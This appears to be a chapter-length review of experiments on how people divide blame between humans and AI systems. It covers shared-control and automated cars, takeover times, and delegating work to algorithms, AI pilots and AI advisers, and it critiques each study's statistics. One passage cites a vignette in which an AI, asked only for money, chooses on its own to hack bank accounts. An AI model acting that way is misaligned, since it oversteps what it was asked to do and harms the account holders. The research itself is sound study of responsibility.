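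People don't generally blame machines less outside shared control, either. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, found that people at first blamed a self-driving car slightly more than a taxi driver for the same collision (64.0 against 59.8), but the difference disappeared once they learned more about the case. Participants in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* also blamed machines more than people for the same driving mistakes.

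Participants rated the people and the machines as about equally good drivers, and these ratings did not explain the drop in blame either. Awad and colleagues leave the cause open.

Participants may expect the person to have the final say. If so, a person who does not override the machine has in effect approved its actions, and a machine that does not override the person may seem to be deferring as it should. Participants would excuse the machine in both cases, but not when it overrules a person or when no person is in control. This explanation would fit the whole table, but the experiments did not test it. A researcher could test this by telling some participants that the machine monitor must overrule the driver whenever a life is at risk. If participants excuse the machine because it defers, they should then blame it more.

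Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found a similar pattern in a story about theft. The human got more blame than the AI when both had done wrong, but less when only the AI had. Participants again rated each party separately. When a user told an AI to hack bank accounts and it did so, participants gave the user 87 points of blame and the AI 47. When the AI gave the instruction and the person did the hacking, the person still got 87 and the AI got 57. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to get it by hacking, the AI got 78 and the user 45.

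### What the regression adds

Awad and colleagues summarise their results with a regression, an equation that estimates how much each feature of a driver adds to the rating. For the missed interventions in Study 1, the version they published in 2020 is:

rating = 60.5 + 16.9 × *human* − 1.8 × *last*

Here *human* is 1 for a person and 0 for a machine, and *last* is 1 for the monitor, who acts last, and 0 for the main driver. For a human monitor, the equation predicts 60.5 + 16.9 − 1.8 = 75.6. The actual averages were 72.7 when the main driver was a machine and 74.0 when the main driver was a person, so the prediction is close but slightly high.

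The equation is less accurate for a machine monitor. It predicts 60.5 − 1.8 = 58.7, whereas participants gave 53.4 when the main driver was human and 68.5 when it was another machine. The equation has no term for the partner, so it predicts the same value for both cars. The 16.9 is an average difference between humans and machines across all four cars, so it can't show whether people were blaming humans more or machines less. Distinguishing the two requires the averages for each car.

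### Five studies, and a much smaller gap in the last

The researchers estimated the same two effects in every study. The participant counts for Studies 2 and 3 include only people who read about a mixed car.

| Study | Participants | What was different | Extra points for being human | Extra points for acting last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Four kinds of two-driver car | 16.9 | −1.8 |
| 2 | 382 | Mixed cars beside one-driver cars | 17.5 | −6.8 |
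| 3 | 389 | Every choice kills somebody | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 375 | Story laid out as a news article | 10.7 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 2,000 | Same article, national sample | 2.6 | 1.4 |

In Study 3, the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. In the missed intervention, they stayed on course and killed the five. Ratings for both drivers were low, around 40, probably because many people do not consider refusing to steer into a bystander a mistake. If neither driver has clearly erred, there is less fault to divide unevenly.

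The 2018 version of the paper reported no effect of driver type in this study, but the 2020 version counted the study as a replication. The ratings are less dramatic than either description. In the 2018 figures, humans scored 2.3 points higher than machines as main drivers and 5.1 points higher as monitors. The 2018 analysis estimated the effect for main drivers alone, and the result missed the researchers' strict 1 per cent threshold. The 2020 analysis excluded participants who had judged the car's programmer and gave a single estimate for both roles.

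The more important contrast is between Studies 4 and 5, which used the same article and question but different samples. Study 4 used Mechanical Turk again, while the polling company YouGov recruited a sample representative of the US population for Study 5. The extra blame for being human fell from 10.7 points in Study 4 to 2.6 in Study 5. The 95 per cent intervals, roughly 6 to 15 and 1 to 4, do not overlap, so the size of the effect apparently depends on who answers. The national sample was older than the Mechanical Turk samples whose ages we know, with a median of 49 against about 33, and fewer of its members had degrees. Either difference might matter, as might something else about people who answer surveys for a living.

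According to the two equations, the Mechanical Turk participants gave a machine main driver 61.0 and a human one 71.8, while the national sample gave 65.9 and 68.5. Jurors come from the general population, so the national sample in Study 5 is the better guide to what they would think, and it blamed the two drivers almost equally. The 2.6-point difference is statistically significant (p = .003), but with 2,000 participants even a small difference will be. It seems widespread, though, since 33 of the 40 demographic groups the researchers looked at put more blame on the human.

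Neither Study 4 nor Study 5 included a car with two humans or two machines, so we can't tell whether the remaining gap in the national sample comes from people blaming the machine less, as in Study 1, or blaming the human more.

### Does the last to act get more blame?

According to the research that Carro and Lagnado review, people often judge a later event in a chain to be more of a cause than an earlier one. The monitor in a missed intervention has the last chance to save the man, so people might blame the monitor more. If the last to act were also usually a person, this effect of timing could look like a bias against humans.

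The last column of the table gives almost no support to the idea that acting last brings more blame. Acting last made little difference in four of the studies, and in Study 2 it went with nearly seven points less blame. The only statistically significant increase was 1.7 points in Study 3, and it was barely significant (p = .045). In the car with two humans, participants gave the main driver 73.5 points of blame and the monitor 74.0. The clearest evidence against the idea comes from the car with a human main driver and a machine monitor, where the machine acted last but received 24 points less blame than the person.

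Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *When contributions make a difference*, found that the last player in a team game gets less blame if the team has already lost before that player's turn. In the car case, the man is still alive when the monitor's turn comes, so the monitor does not have that excuse.

However, the monitor always acts last in these stories. People might put extra blame both on whoever acts last and on whoever has the main job of driving, and the two tendencies could cancel out. A researcher could separate them with a story in which the monitor gives advice first and the main driver then makes the final decision. The existing data do rule out acting last as the reason humans get more blame than machines, since humans got more in both roles.

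### Watching a driver and taking over from one

Strictly speaking, none of these cars hands over control. The machine keeps driving and never warns the person to take the wheel. The person could override it at any time but does not. By contrast, a recipient who has just taken over is the only one driving when the crash happens, and may have had only a few seconds to understand the situation.

The wording of the story also makes the human monitor look unusually bad. He "decided to not override", which suggests that he saw the man, understood the danger and let the car kill him. People who supervise machines more often fail because their attention has drifted. A high rating for somebody who knowingly does nothing is weak evidence of how people would judge somebody who looked away. They might judge that person harshly too, since in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*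 people mostly blamed the driver even when they accepted that the driver had become less able to intervene.

In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg studied a car whose control could pass between a person and an AI. Fifty participants watched simulated commutes on a small grid of streets. The person knew about road closures, the AI knew about traffic, and one of them started driving. Partway through, the AI asked the person which of them should drive the rest of the way. They arrived late in all 16 commutes, and participants rated how responsible the person and the AI each were.

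The ratings of the person depended partly on whether the opposite choice would have got them to work on time. How much the AI had actually contributed to the delay was enough to predict its ratings. So when control can move, people also judge the decision to move it or keep it where it is. Awad's monitors have no such decision to make, and someone who has to take over in an emergency may have no real choice about it either. (Being late for work is also a much smaller harm than killing a pedestrian, so the amounts of blame are not comparable.)

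### Should juries set the standard?

Because of these findings, Awad and colleagues think that federal law may have to set safety standards for shared-control cars. They reason that if the standards emerge from jury verdicts instead, and jurors blame the machine too little when both drivers err, manufacturers will pay too little for their cars' mistakes and have less reason to fix them. As a precedent, they note that until the 1960s, American carmakers largely escaped liability when a crash injured the people inside the car, because the blame went to bad driving. It took regulation to establish that a car should protect its occupants in a crash, whoever caused it.

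Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's statement that the public, and perhaps the courts, would tend to "absolve" the technology. That claim is too strong for the national sample, in which participants gave the machine about 66 points of blame out of 100 and the person only two or three more. It also assumes that the machine deserves the 68 points it gets in the all-machine car. Perhaps it does, and participants are too lenient when a person is present, or perhaps they are too hard on two machines because there is nobody else in the car to blame. The experiments contain no independent measure of how much fault the machine should bear.

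It is also uncertain whether jury verdicts would match these ratings. As in Avery's experiments, participants answered alone, without deliberating as jurors do. The researchers accept that expert witnesses and careful instructions can help jurors, but expect some bias to remain. They take press coverage of early Tesla and Uber crashes, which focused on the drivers, as a sign that their results hold outside the survey, though this coverage doesn't show how jurors would decide.

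Regulation also depends on public opinion. Awad and colleagues worry that if people do not see the machine as being at fault, "the sort of public pressure that drives regulation might be lacking". The leniency that makes juries unreliable would then also make Congress slow to replace them. After a bad intervention, the pressure might instead be excessive. A machine that overrides a careful driver and kills someone gets 84 points of blame, and the researchers fear that a few such crashes could turn people against automated cars that would save lives overall. Legislators would feel that anger as much as jurors would, so moving the decision from courts to Congress helps only if those who write the standard rely more on crash data than on the latest crash. The researchers do not propose a standard and call its content an open question.

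## Crashes after a car hands control back to its driver

In Avery's driving studies, unlike in Awad and colleagues' stories, the car always prompts the driver to take over before the crash. For Study 1, Avery told thirty Americans eligible for jury service about a company whose AI makes most of a car's driving decisions. The AI had performed well in testing and on real roads, and it prompted the driver to take over when a situation exceeded its capabilities. Participants then read sixteen short crash reports in random order and rated fault in each on a relative scale from 0 (the driver) to 100 (the AI).

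The average was 12.53 (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 18), much closer to the human end of the scale than the 37.58 Avery found for a judge advised by an AI. No report had an average above 27.

Participants might have thought it pointless to blame software but still wanted to blame the people behind it. Avery tested this with two new groups of thirty, who read the same reports. In Study 1A the top of the scale was "definitely the developers of the AI", and the average was 12.45. In Study 1B it was "definitely the company that created the AI", and the average was 15.36. Avery suggests that people either treat the AI, its developers and its owner as a single party, or regard a group of people much as they regard a machine. A simpler possibility is that the driver was at fault in many of these reports.

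### Sorting the reports by delay

In report H, the AI hands control to the driver in torrential rain. An hour later, the driver hits another vehicle while changing lanes. It is hard to fault the AI, which detected that it could not see, gave up control as its makers intended, and had stopped driving well before the crash. Blaming the driver for this crash therefore does not show a bias against people who take over from machines.

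In eight of the sixteen reports, the driver is at the wheel for between ten minutes and an hour before the crash. In the other eight, the crash comes within about a minute of the handoff, or "shortly" after it. Avery does not compare the two groups, but he gives the average for every report. The table groups those averages by delay and by the reason for the handoff, which was either a slightly congested area or a heavy rainstorm that blocked the car's cameras.

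| Crash report | Driver or AI (Study 1) | Driver or developers (1A) | Driver or company (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion, crash soon after | 13.0 | 13.2 | 15.9 |
| Rainstorm, crash soon after | 20.1 | 27.5 | 27.3 |
| **All eight early crashes** | **16.5** | **20.3** | **21.6** |
| Congestion, crash 10 to 30 minutes later | 8.2 | 5.1 | 10.4 |
| Rainstorm, crash 15 to 60 minutes later | 8.8 | 4.1 | 7.9 |
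| **All eight late crashes** | **8.5** | **4.6** | **9.1** |

Participants blamed drivers less if they had just taken over. Avery wrote the reports in matching pairs, one with a crash soon after the handoff and one with a later crash. In all three studies, participants blamed the machine's side more for the earlier crash in all eight pairs. His article doesn't include the individual answers needed for a significance test, but three separate groups are unlikely to have produced such a consistent pattern by chance.

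In the early crashes, a rainstorm moved the average judgment 7 to 14 points away from the driver compared with light congestion, but in the late crashes it made almost no difference. A careful juror would make the same distinction, since a sudden storm makes it harder to take over but is a poor excuse for someone who has been driving in it for an hour.

Avery's overall average of 12.53 therefore combines late and early crashes. For the late crashes, a score near zero is about right. Only the early crashes can show whether people blame a driver who had too little time, and their averages of 16.5 to 21.6 are still well towards the driver's end of the scale. But not all of these are hard cases, because three of the eight reports give the driver a full minute and four describe a "fender-bender at a red light", which most drivers should be able to avoid.

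Participants made no allowance for lost practice. Four reports involve a version of the AI that hands over a couple of times on a typical trip, and four otherwise similar reports involve a version that hands over less than once a month. In each study, participants assigned about one point less fault to the version that rarely hands over. That version ought to bear more of the fault, because someone who hardly ever drives should find it harder to take over. People may not know that skills fade, or they may have taken rare handoffs as a sign of a better car. The reports do not mention practice as a problem, so participants had to work that out themselves.

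### A rainstorm and a crash moments later

In report G, the AI has been driving for hours between Florida and Georgia when heavy rain blocks its cameras. It tells the driver to take over, and the car crashes "just moments later". In every study, this report drew the most blame for the machine's side, with averages of 27.0 for the AI, 36.4 for the developers and 33.2 for the company.

The closest comparison is report C, in which the car crashes on a trip to the gym, one minute after a handoff in the rain. It averaged 18.3, 26.7 and 26.0. In report G, the driver has had less time since the handoff and has also been idle for hours. The shorter time probably explains most of the difference. In two of the congestion reports, which differ mainly in how long the AI had been driving, participants gave the driver slightly more of the fault after six hours than after five minutes.

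Report G, where the driver had the least chance to act, is also the weakest case for Avery's claim that people consistently blame the driver. When thirty people rated whether the driver or the developers were more at fault, the average was 36.4, which is on the driver's side of the midpoint (p = .02). But Avery ran sixteen tests, which made it more likely that at least one would look significant by luck, and after correcting for this the p-value was .35. The ratings therefore don't clearly show that people blamed the driver more than the developers.

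But if "moments" means two or three seconds, the driver deserves very little blame, and the average should be at 50 or above. All three averages are below that, so participants seem to have moved in the right direction but not far enough. However, "moments" could also mean twenty seconds, and the report doesn't describe what the driver did in that time or how the crash happened. Participants had to fill in these details, and one who imagined a driver braking too late would reach a different verdict from one who imagined a car already sliding.

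### Seven words for fault

Study 1C tested whether the result depended on the word "fault". Avery gave 35 new participants one report each and asked who was at fault, who caused the crash, who deserved the blame and who should be legally liable or legally responsible. He also asked about factual and proximate cause, and briefly defined each. The top of the scale now meant the AI together with its developers and parent company.

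All seven averages fell between 22.8 (legal liability) and 29.1 (factual cause), and the differences between them were not significant. Avery concludes that people use the terms more or less interchangeably. However, each participant answered all seven questions in one sitting, which encourages consistent answers, and 35 people is too few to detect small differences. The factual cause result is the most informative, because if both parties are factual causes of a crash after a handoff, as Avery holds, the average should be close to 50 rather than 29.1.

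The average for fault in Study 1C was 24.5, about twice that in Study 1. People may blame the machine's side more when they can blame the AI, its developers and the company at once, or a driver may seem less guilty to someone who has not just read fifteen other reports. Avery changed both factors together, so his data cannot be used to separate their effects.

Avery also asked participants to rate the driver and the machine's side separately on a few questions, from 0 ("definitely not") through 50 ("unsure") to 100 ("definitely yes"). On whether each had violated norms for behaviour, the average was 51.6 for the driver and 29.4 for the machine's side. On whether each one's behaviour was morally wrong, the averages were 41.9 and 24.6. As a group, participants were unsure whether the driver had done anything wrong and surer that the machine's side had not, though averages near 50 could also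 come from people who disagreed sharply with one another.

A rating of 12 or 24 on the main scale may therefore mean only that the driver seemed the likelier of two weak candidates. The separate ratings also pose a problem for Avery's explanation that people see the driver as the cause because they think the driver acted wrongly. Participants did rate the driver higher than the machine for wrongdoing, as the explanation requires, but they were much more confident that the driver was the cause than that the driver's behaviour was wrong.

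### No version with a human sender

None of these four studies includes a case where one person hands the wheel to another. Participants may simply blame whoever is driving when a car crashes, which is a reasonable rule of thumb for ordinary cars. The bail experiment cannot rule this out, because its judge received only advice.

A proper comparison could use a car with two sets of controls. One group would read that an instructor had been driving for hours, lost sight of the road in a rainstorm and told the other person to take over, with a crash moments later. Another group would read the same report with an AI in the instructor's place. Study 1 shows that people blame drivers heavily after a machine-to-human handoff. Until someone runs this test, it is unclear whether they do so because the sender is a machine.

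### Drivers whose attention had drifted

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers and colleagues (2022) asked more directly whether people excuse a driver who was less able to act. They randomly gave 250 people with driving licences one of five stories each. In every story, a partially automated car drives without trouble for a long time, then meets a situation it does not recognise and prompts the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to take over, and the car crashes.

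The stories differ in what the driver was doing beforehand. In one, the driver is paying full attention to the car and the road. In two others, the driver is briefly distracted, either by choice (looking away for a few seconds to find a podcast) or unintentionally (thinking about dinner). In the last two, the distraction lasts a few minutes and is again either chosen (reading the news on the car's screen) or unintentional (daydreaming about a holiday).

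Participants rated how aware the driver was and how able the driver was to take control. They then rated how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer each were. Each rating was separate and ran from 0 to 100.

Participants rated distracted drivers about 31 points less aware than the attentive one, and the researchers' estimates imply a rating about 23 points lower for ability to take control. But participants held distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible, with a 99 per cent confidence interval of 0.3 to 21.5. They rated the car about 65 points less responsible than the driver and the manufacturer about 56 points less, and neither rating rose significantly when the driver was less able to act.

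How able the driver seemed had no detectable effect on blame. The researchers estimate that each extra point of perceived ability added 0.07 points of responsibility, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.23. Even at the top of that interval, a driver who seemed 23 points less able would get only about five points less blame. *Attention all ‘drivers’* similarly reports that what the driver was doing at the time of the crash made no significant difference to blame, although drivers of more highly automated cars were blamed less.

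Beckers and colleagues argue that a driver's responsibility should not exceed the driver's ability to control the car, and they call the excess a "culpability gap". This is too simple as a general rule. A drunk driver has little ability to avoid a crash but deserves a great deal of blame, because they chose to drink. Similarly, a driver who must supervise the car but reads the news for several minutes has caused their own inability to avoid a crash. Many participants reasoned this way in their written comments, saying that the driver had agreed to supervise the car but had not done so.

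The charge of unfair blame is stronger for the daydreaming driver, since nobody decides to let their mind wander, and long stretches of watching a machine make it likely. Participants blamed this driver about as much as the one who chose to look away (the difference was 4.4 points, with an interval that includes zero). By Porter and colleagues' standard, a duty has to be achievable, and unbroken attention to a car that has driven well for a long time probably is not. Most participants had little experience of this problem, since 201 of the 250 never or rarely drove a partially automated car.

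The attentive driver is more puzzling. This driver did what the car's makers ask, and the gap between the driver and the car was not significantly smaller than in the other stories. Participants may have wondered why somebody who was watching the road still failed to act, and concluded that the driver was incompetent. The story doesn't say how many seconds the driver had, so they could not tell whether anyone would have managed it. (There is also a flaw in the comparison of short and long distractions. In the published wording, the long daydream takes the driver's attention away for only "a few seconds", the same as the short one.)

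Some participants' comments give evidence against Avery's idea that blame withheld from a machine goes to the nearest human. Participants who wrote that the car was only a machine, and so could not be blamed, generally gave less responsibility to the driver and the manufacturer as well. They seem to have been more inclined to treat the crash as nobody's fault. They were a minority, however, and the researchers did not set out to test Avery's idea.

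Like Avery, Beckers and colleagues include no human sender, but their stories make the driver's duty clearer. Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the driver must watch the road the whole time, while at Level 3 the driver may do something else until the car asks for help. Beckers and colleagues' driver has to supervise, as at Level 2. Avery's introduction does not say whether the driver had to keep watching, so some of his participants may have blamed the driver for inattention that the car's makers had said was acceptable. Mercedes and BMW are giving up Level 3 for now, according to *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, an article in the German car-trade publication Autohaus, so drivers of their cars will usually still have to supervise.

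### How long a takeover takes

To judge whether a driver had a real chance to respond, we need to know how long people take to react to a takeover request, the signal to resume driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. In one analysis it cites, covering 520 cases, the average was 2.72 seconds, but averages in different studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In another set of 1,143 takeovers, in cars from four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds.

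These figures are lower than the five, eight and forty seconds in the studies Avery collects, mainly because they measure an earlier stage of the driver's response. Liang and colleagues measure the time to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than about two degrees or pressing the brake more than a tenth of the way. Avery's longer figures are for regaining proper control of the car or a full sense of what is happening around it.

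Most drivers respond within a few seconds, but a minority take much longer, which the averages don't show. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites an experiment without any emergency in which response times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. If a car allows only the average time, many drivers won't have enough.

The time budget is the time between the request and the point where the car can no longer handle the situation. It has to cover both the driver's response and whatever the driver then needs to do, so researchers add a margin to the response time. Experimenters have often used a budget of seven seconds, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers still have a poor grasp of the situation after seven seconds and that most may need longer in real traffic. Researchers recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. The average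 is nearly nine seconds, made up of 2.65 seconds for the response and a margin of 6 seconds. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it, so more time is not always better, and it is hard for a law to set one transition period for everybody.

Wang and Zhou examined 6,206 takeovers from Level 2 systems on real roads. In 2,031 of them, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of those cases, the minimum time to collision, meaning the seconds left before the two vehicles would hit if neither changed speed, was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after they took control.

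These conditions were favourable because, in about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had started to act before the system switched off, and so had already noticed a reason to intervene. If the danger usually keeps growing for a second or so even then, a crash in the first moments after a handoff is weak evidence that the driver did something wrong.

### How far blame follows the chance to act

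By these figures, the drivers in Avery's eight late crashes had far more time than they needed, as did those in the three rainstorm reports with a full minute, so blaming them is mostly sound. The driver in report G may have had less than the recommended minimum, and Beckers and colleagues' drivers, who had to take over "immediately", almost certainly had less. An alert driver can begin to brake in a second or two but may still crash.

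In Avery's studies, participants blamed the driver more when the driver had more chance to act, though the relationship was weak. Beckers and colleagues detected no such relationship. The studies' designs may explain part of the difference. Avery's participants read sixteen reports in a row, which makes a difference between one minute and one hour stand out, whereas each of Beckers and colleagues' participants read a single story and had nothing to compare it with. Jurors hear one case, so they are closer to Beckers and colleagues' participants.

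Blame may also depend on why the driver had difficulty. Avery's drivers were short of time or caught in a storm, neither of which was their fault. Beckers and colleagues' drivers were less able to act because they were distracted, and participants apparently did not excuse them because they saw the distraction as a failing. If so, people do consider what a driver could have done, but make little allowance for limits that seem to come from the driver. This is a serious problem for judging handoffs from machines, because long use of a reliable machine tends to cause inattention and loss of practice, which look like personal failings.

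A direct test would give each participant one story about an attentive driver and vary only the time between the car's request to take over and the crash, for example two, ten or sixty seconds. If people blamed the driver as much after two seconds as after sixty, that would be clear evidence of nearest-human bias.

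## People who give a task to a machine or to another person

A person who delegates a task is the sender in a handoff, whereas a driver who takes over from a car is the recipient. If harm follows, the sender can point out that someone or something else did it. Observers might think it was careless to trust a machine, or they might be lenient because they think a person has even less control over a machine's failure than over a colleague's.

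Lufthansa's fares rose sharply in 2017 after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. The airline blamed its automated booking system, and the president of Germany's cartel office replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) use this example in *Hiding Behind Machines* to introduce an experiment on whether people can avoid blame by giving a task to a machine.

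### Letting someone else solve the puzzles

The experiment had 149 participants at a German university. Each had five minutes to solve ten visual logic puzzles, and chose afterward whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. The delegate was another participant for 76 of them and an algorithm for the other 73. The researchers programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room, and showed participants a chart of how often their possible delegate made mistakes. One of the ten answers, drawn at random, determined whether a third person received a bonus.

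That third person could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4. They set four amounts in advance, one each for success and failure with and without delegation, and only the amount that matched what happened took effect. The table gives the average amounts, converted from the experiment's own currency.

| What happened | Delegate was a person | Delegate was an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Success, own answers | €2.03 | €2.38 |
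| Success, delegate's answers | €2.09 | €2.70 |
| Failure, own answers | €0.73 | €0.85 |
| Failure, delegate's answers | €0.83 | €1.30 |

All eight averages are rewards, so "punishment" here means a smaller reward. After a failure, people who had used the algorithm got 44 cents more than people who had relied on their own answers (p = .041). People who had used another participant got 10 cents more, a difference that was not statistically significant. Feier and colleagues (2022) conclude that delegating to a machine, but not to a person, protects people from punishment.

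The data only weakly support that conclusion. The researchers tested each column of the table separately and never tested whether 44 cents differs from 10. I estimate from their p-values that the 34-cent gap has a p-value of about .2, so it could easily be chance. They also chose their sample size to detect a difference within a column, not between columns. People who used the algorithm also got 32 cents more when it succeeded. That difference is not significant either, but it suggests that participants may have mildly approved of using the algorithm whatever happened, rather than excusing its failures.

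Earlier research found that delegating to people deflects blame. According to a review in *Blame the Machine?*, people hurt by an unpopular decision tend to blame whoever carried it out rather than whoever was responsible for it. Delegating to people did not deflect blame in Feier and colleagues' study, perhaps because the delegates had only got a puzzle wrong rather than done something mean.

### Sending a robot to war

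*Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, 2024) reports that people in its stories were clearly blamed less when they delegated a task to a machine than when they did the harm themselves. Participants blamed human drivers more than users of autonomous vehicles for the same harm, and blamed soldiers who acted themselves more than soldiers who had passed their duties to robots. The less involved the person was, or the less they knew about the programming that led to the harm, the more participants blamed the manufacturer and the technology company's executives. The pattern was the same whether participants rated each party separately or divided a fixed total of blame among them.

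Their answers are unsurprising, since a driver who hits someone has done something that a passenger has not. To learn whether people are blamed less when they delegate to a machine than when they delegate to a person, we need a story in which the delegate is a machine in some versions and a person in others.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) describe a general who sends an aircraft to attack an enemy factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. In one version the pilot is a man called Woods, and in the other it is an AI called EMEX2. The 307 participants, from the United States, Japan and Germany, each read one version and rated the general and the pilot separately on a scale from 1 to 7.

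Participants held the general more morally responsible when he had sent the AI rather than the human pilot, with medium-sized effects in all three countries (d = 0.58 to 0.73). They held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, with a medium effect in the United States (d = 0.62) and a very large one in Germany (d = 1.22). The average for general and pilot together hardly changed, so participants seem to have moved responsibility from the machine to the person who sent it. Kneer and Christen also write that people "partly exculpate" commanders who work with an autonomous system, but the participants' ratings show the reverse.

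The extra blame isn't necessarily unfair. The general ordered no war crime in either version, but the story describes the human pilot as "experienced" and the AI as "fully capable of taking its own decisions". A reader could reasonably think that sending an AI to make its own decisions about bombing was riskier than sending the pilot. In the puzzle experiment, nobody could think this about the algorithm, because everyone had seen that it was as reliable as a person. That may be why the results of the two experiments differ in direction.

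### Passengers in driverless cars

*Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) compared three people who had delegated the driving to a person or a machine: a passenger in a taxi with a human driver, a passenger in a driverless taxi, and an owner riding in their own driverless car. None of them could steer, and the driverless cars had no steering wheel or pedals. The paper reports seven experiments with 2,668 participants in China and South Korea. In the main story, the car hits a pedestrian who suddenly crosses the road while the owner of the driverless car is looking at a phone. The driving system has malfunctioned.

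In most of the experiments, participants divided ten points of responsibility between the person in the car and one other party: the manufacturer for the private driverless car, the manufacturer and operator for the driverless taxi, and the driver for the ordinary taxi. Across the five experiments that the researchers could combine, passengers in driverless taxis were assigned 0.67 standard deviations more responsibility than passengers in ordinary taxis, and owners of driverless cars were assigned 1.07 standard deviations more than that same group. Participants still put most of the responsibility on the other party.

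One possible flaw is that an ordinary taxi has a driver who is an obvious person to blame, which leaves fewer of the ten points for the passenger. But Zhai and colleagues found the same pattern when participants rated the passenger on a separate scale. The pattern also held when participants imagined being the passenger, although people usually judge themselves leniently.

Zhai and colleagues found that participants in both countries gave all three kinds of passenger about the same rating for control over the driving. A mistaken belief that people in driverless cars could intervene therefore cannot explain why participants held some passengers more responsible than others.

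Foreseeability explained the extra responsibility better. In the last experiment, participants agreed more strongly that people in driverless cars should have expected such an accident and its consequences. The researchers estimate that this difference accounts for about 40 per cent of the owner's extra responsibility and 45 per cent of the driverless-taxi passenger's. In Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking story, participants also thought the human was better able to foresee the harm than the AI, whether the human gave the instruction or carried it out.

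However, Zhai's participants assigned responsibility before they answered the questions about foresight, so blame may have shaped those answers, as it may have shaped the ratings of moral capacity in Avery's study. Zhai and colleagues doubt that these passengers really have more foresight than anyone else. People who hail a licensed driverless taxi know roughly as much about the risk of it hitting someone as people who hail an ordinary taxi.

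Another of their experiments also suggests that foresight is an incomplete explanation. In it, the customer has called the car with a phone app and is still waiting for it when it hits the pedestrian. This time, participants held the driverless-taxi customer no more responsible than the ordinary one, even though someone who orders a driverless taxi can foresee an accident equally well whether waiting for it or riding in it. The result looks more like a literal nearest-human bias, with people blaming the passenger for being in the car. Participants still held absent owners more responsible than ordinary taxi customers, but only by 0.7 points out of ten, so owning the machine seems to matter a little in itself.

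A useful next experiment would be to tell participants that the driverless taxi has the same accident record as taxis with drivers. The passenger's extra responsibility would disappear if people were blaming a choice they thought was risky, and remain if they were blaming the passenger for choosing a machine.

### Managers who follow bad advice

People who expect blame may choose whom to rely on with that in mind. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, in *Managerial advice-taking*, studied 143 managers from German-speaking countries, who played the head of a business that makes walking frames. An adviser, either a human marketing expert or an AI, forecast the next year's sales, and the managers could adjust the forecast before setting production. (The researchers assigned the adviser. The managers chose only how far to follow it.)

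The forecast was deliberately bad. Its method does not suit a growing trend, and sales had been growing, so a manager who wanted to be accurate had reason to change it. Managers earned slightly more for accuracy, and if they missed by more than 10 per cent they had to write a justification to the board. But some managers were excused from the justification if they left the forecast unchanged, however wrong it turned out to be. The researchers call the adviser in this condition "blamable".

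| Adviser | Average change to the forecast | Average error of the final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Human, not blamable | 5.05% | 16.98% |
| Human, blamable | 2.76% | 18.40% |
| AI, not blamable | 5.18% | 16.96% |
| AI, blamable | 5.99% | 16.97% |

Managers who could blame a human expert changed the bad forecast about half as much and made somewhat larger errors, but those who could blame an AI corrected it as much as ever. The option to shift blame was the same in both cases, so managers who only wanted to avoid writing should have used it equally. Aschauer and colleagues think that managers doubted whether a superior would accept blaming an AI. Managers who felt comfortable dealing with the AI, which the researchers treat as a sign that they found it socially competent, did change its forecast less (4.5 per cent against 6.9).

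The groups are small, and the rise in error with a blamable human is not significant by the usual standard (p = .09, on a test for a change in one direction only). The researchers also began with 225 managers and excluded those who failed comprehension questions, which left 87 in the conditions without a way out and 56 in the conditions with one. If the groups started out about equal in size, the exclusions removed far more people from the conditions with a way out, and those who remained may not be comparable.

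In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged decision-makers who had followed selfish advice. They shifted responsibility towards a human adviser by two points more than towards an AI, while individual answers typically varied by about 25 points. This effect is in the same direction as Avery's bail result but much smaller, and participants did not punish the decision-maker any less for having followed a person. The managers' instinct that a human adviser protects them better from blame seems to be right, but the protection is very small unless an employer's rules provide it.

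### Choosing a delegate inside an organisation

The way managers could avoid blame in Aschauer's experiment resembles a common office rule, under which staff must explain why they rejected a recommendation but not why they accepted it. Such a rule protects the manager at the organisation's expense. In the experiment, each walking frame produced above or below demand cost the business €50. On sales of 250,000 frames, the extra 1.4 percentage points of error when managers could blame a human would cost about €175,000. An organisation can remove the incentive by asking for a justification after every large miss, whoever made the forecast. Managers who faced this requirement corrected human and AI advice about equally.

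Feier and colleagues worry that if the public is lenient about machines' failures, companies could automate sensitive decisions to escape blame. They suggest that the law may have to hold companies liable. Hüholt (2026) gives this worry some support, finding that people were more willing to delegate a moral decision to an AI than to a human. But people may delegate for reasons other than avoiding blame. In the puzzle experiment, 56 per cent delegated to the algorithm and 46 per cent to a person, which is not a significant difference, and participants mostly delegated when they expected their own answers to be poor. In *Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025), people investing for someone else could rely on an algorithm. They did not use it more when the other person set rewards and penalties after seeing the result, which is when an excuse would be most useful.

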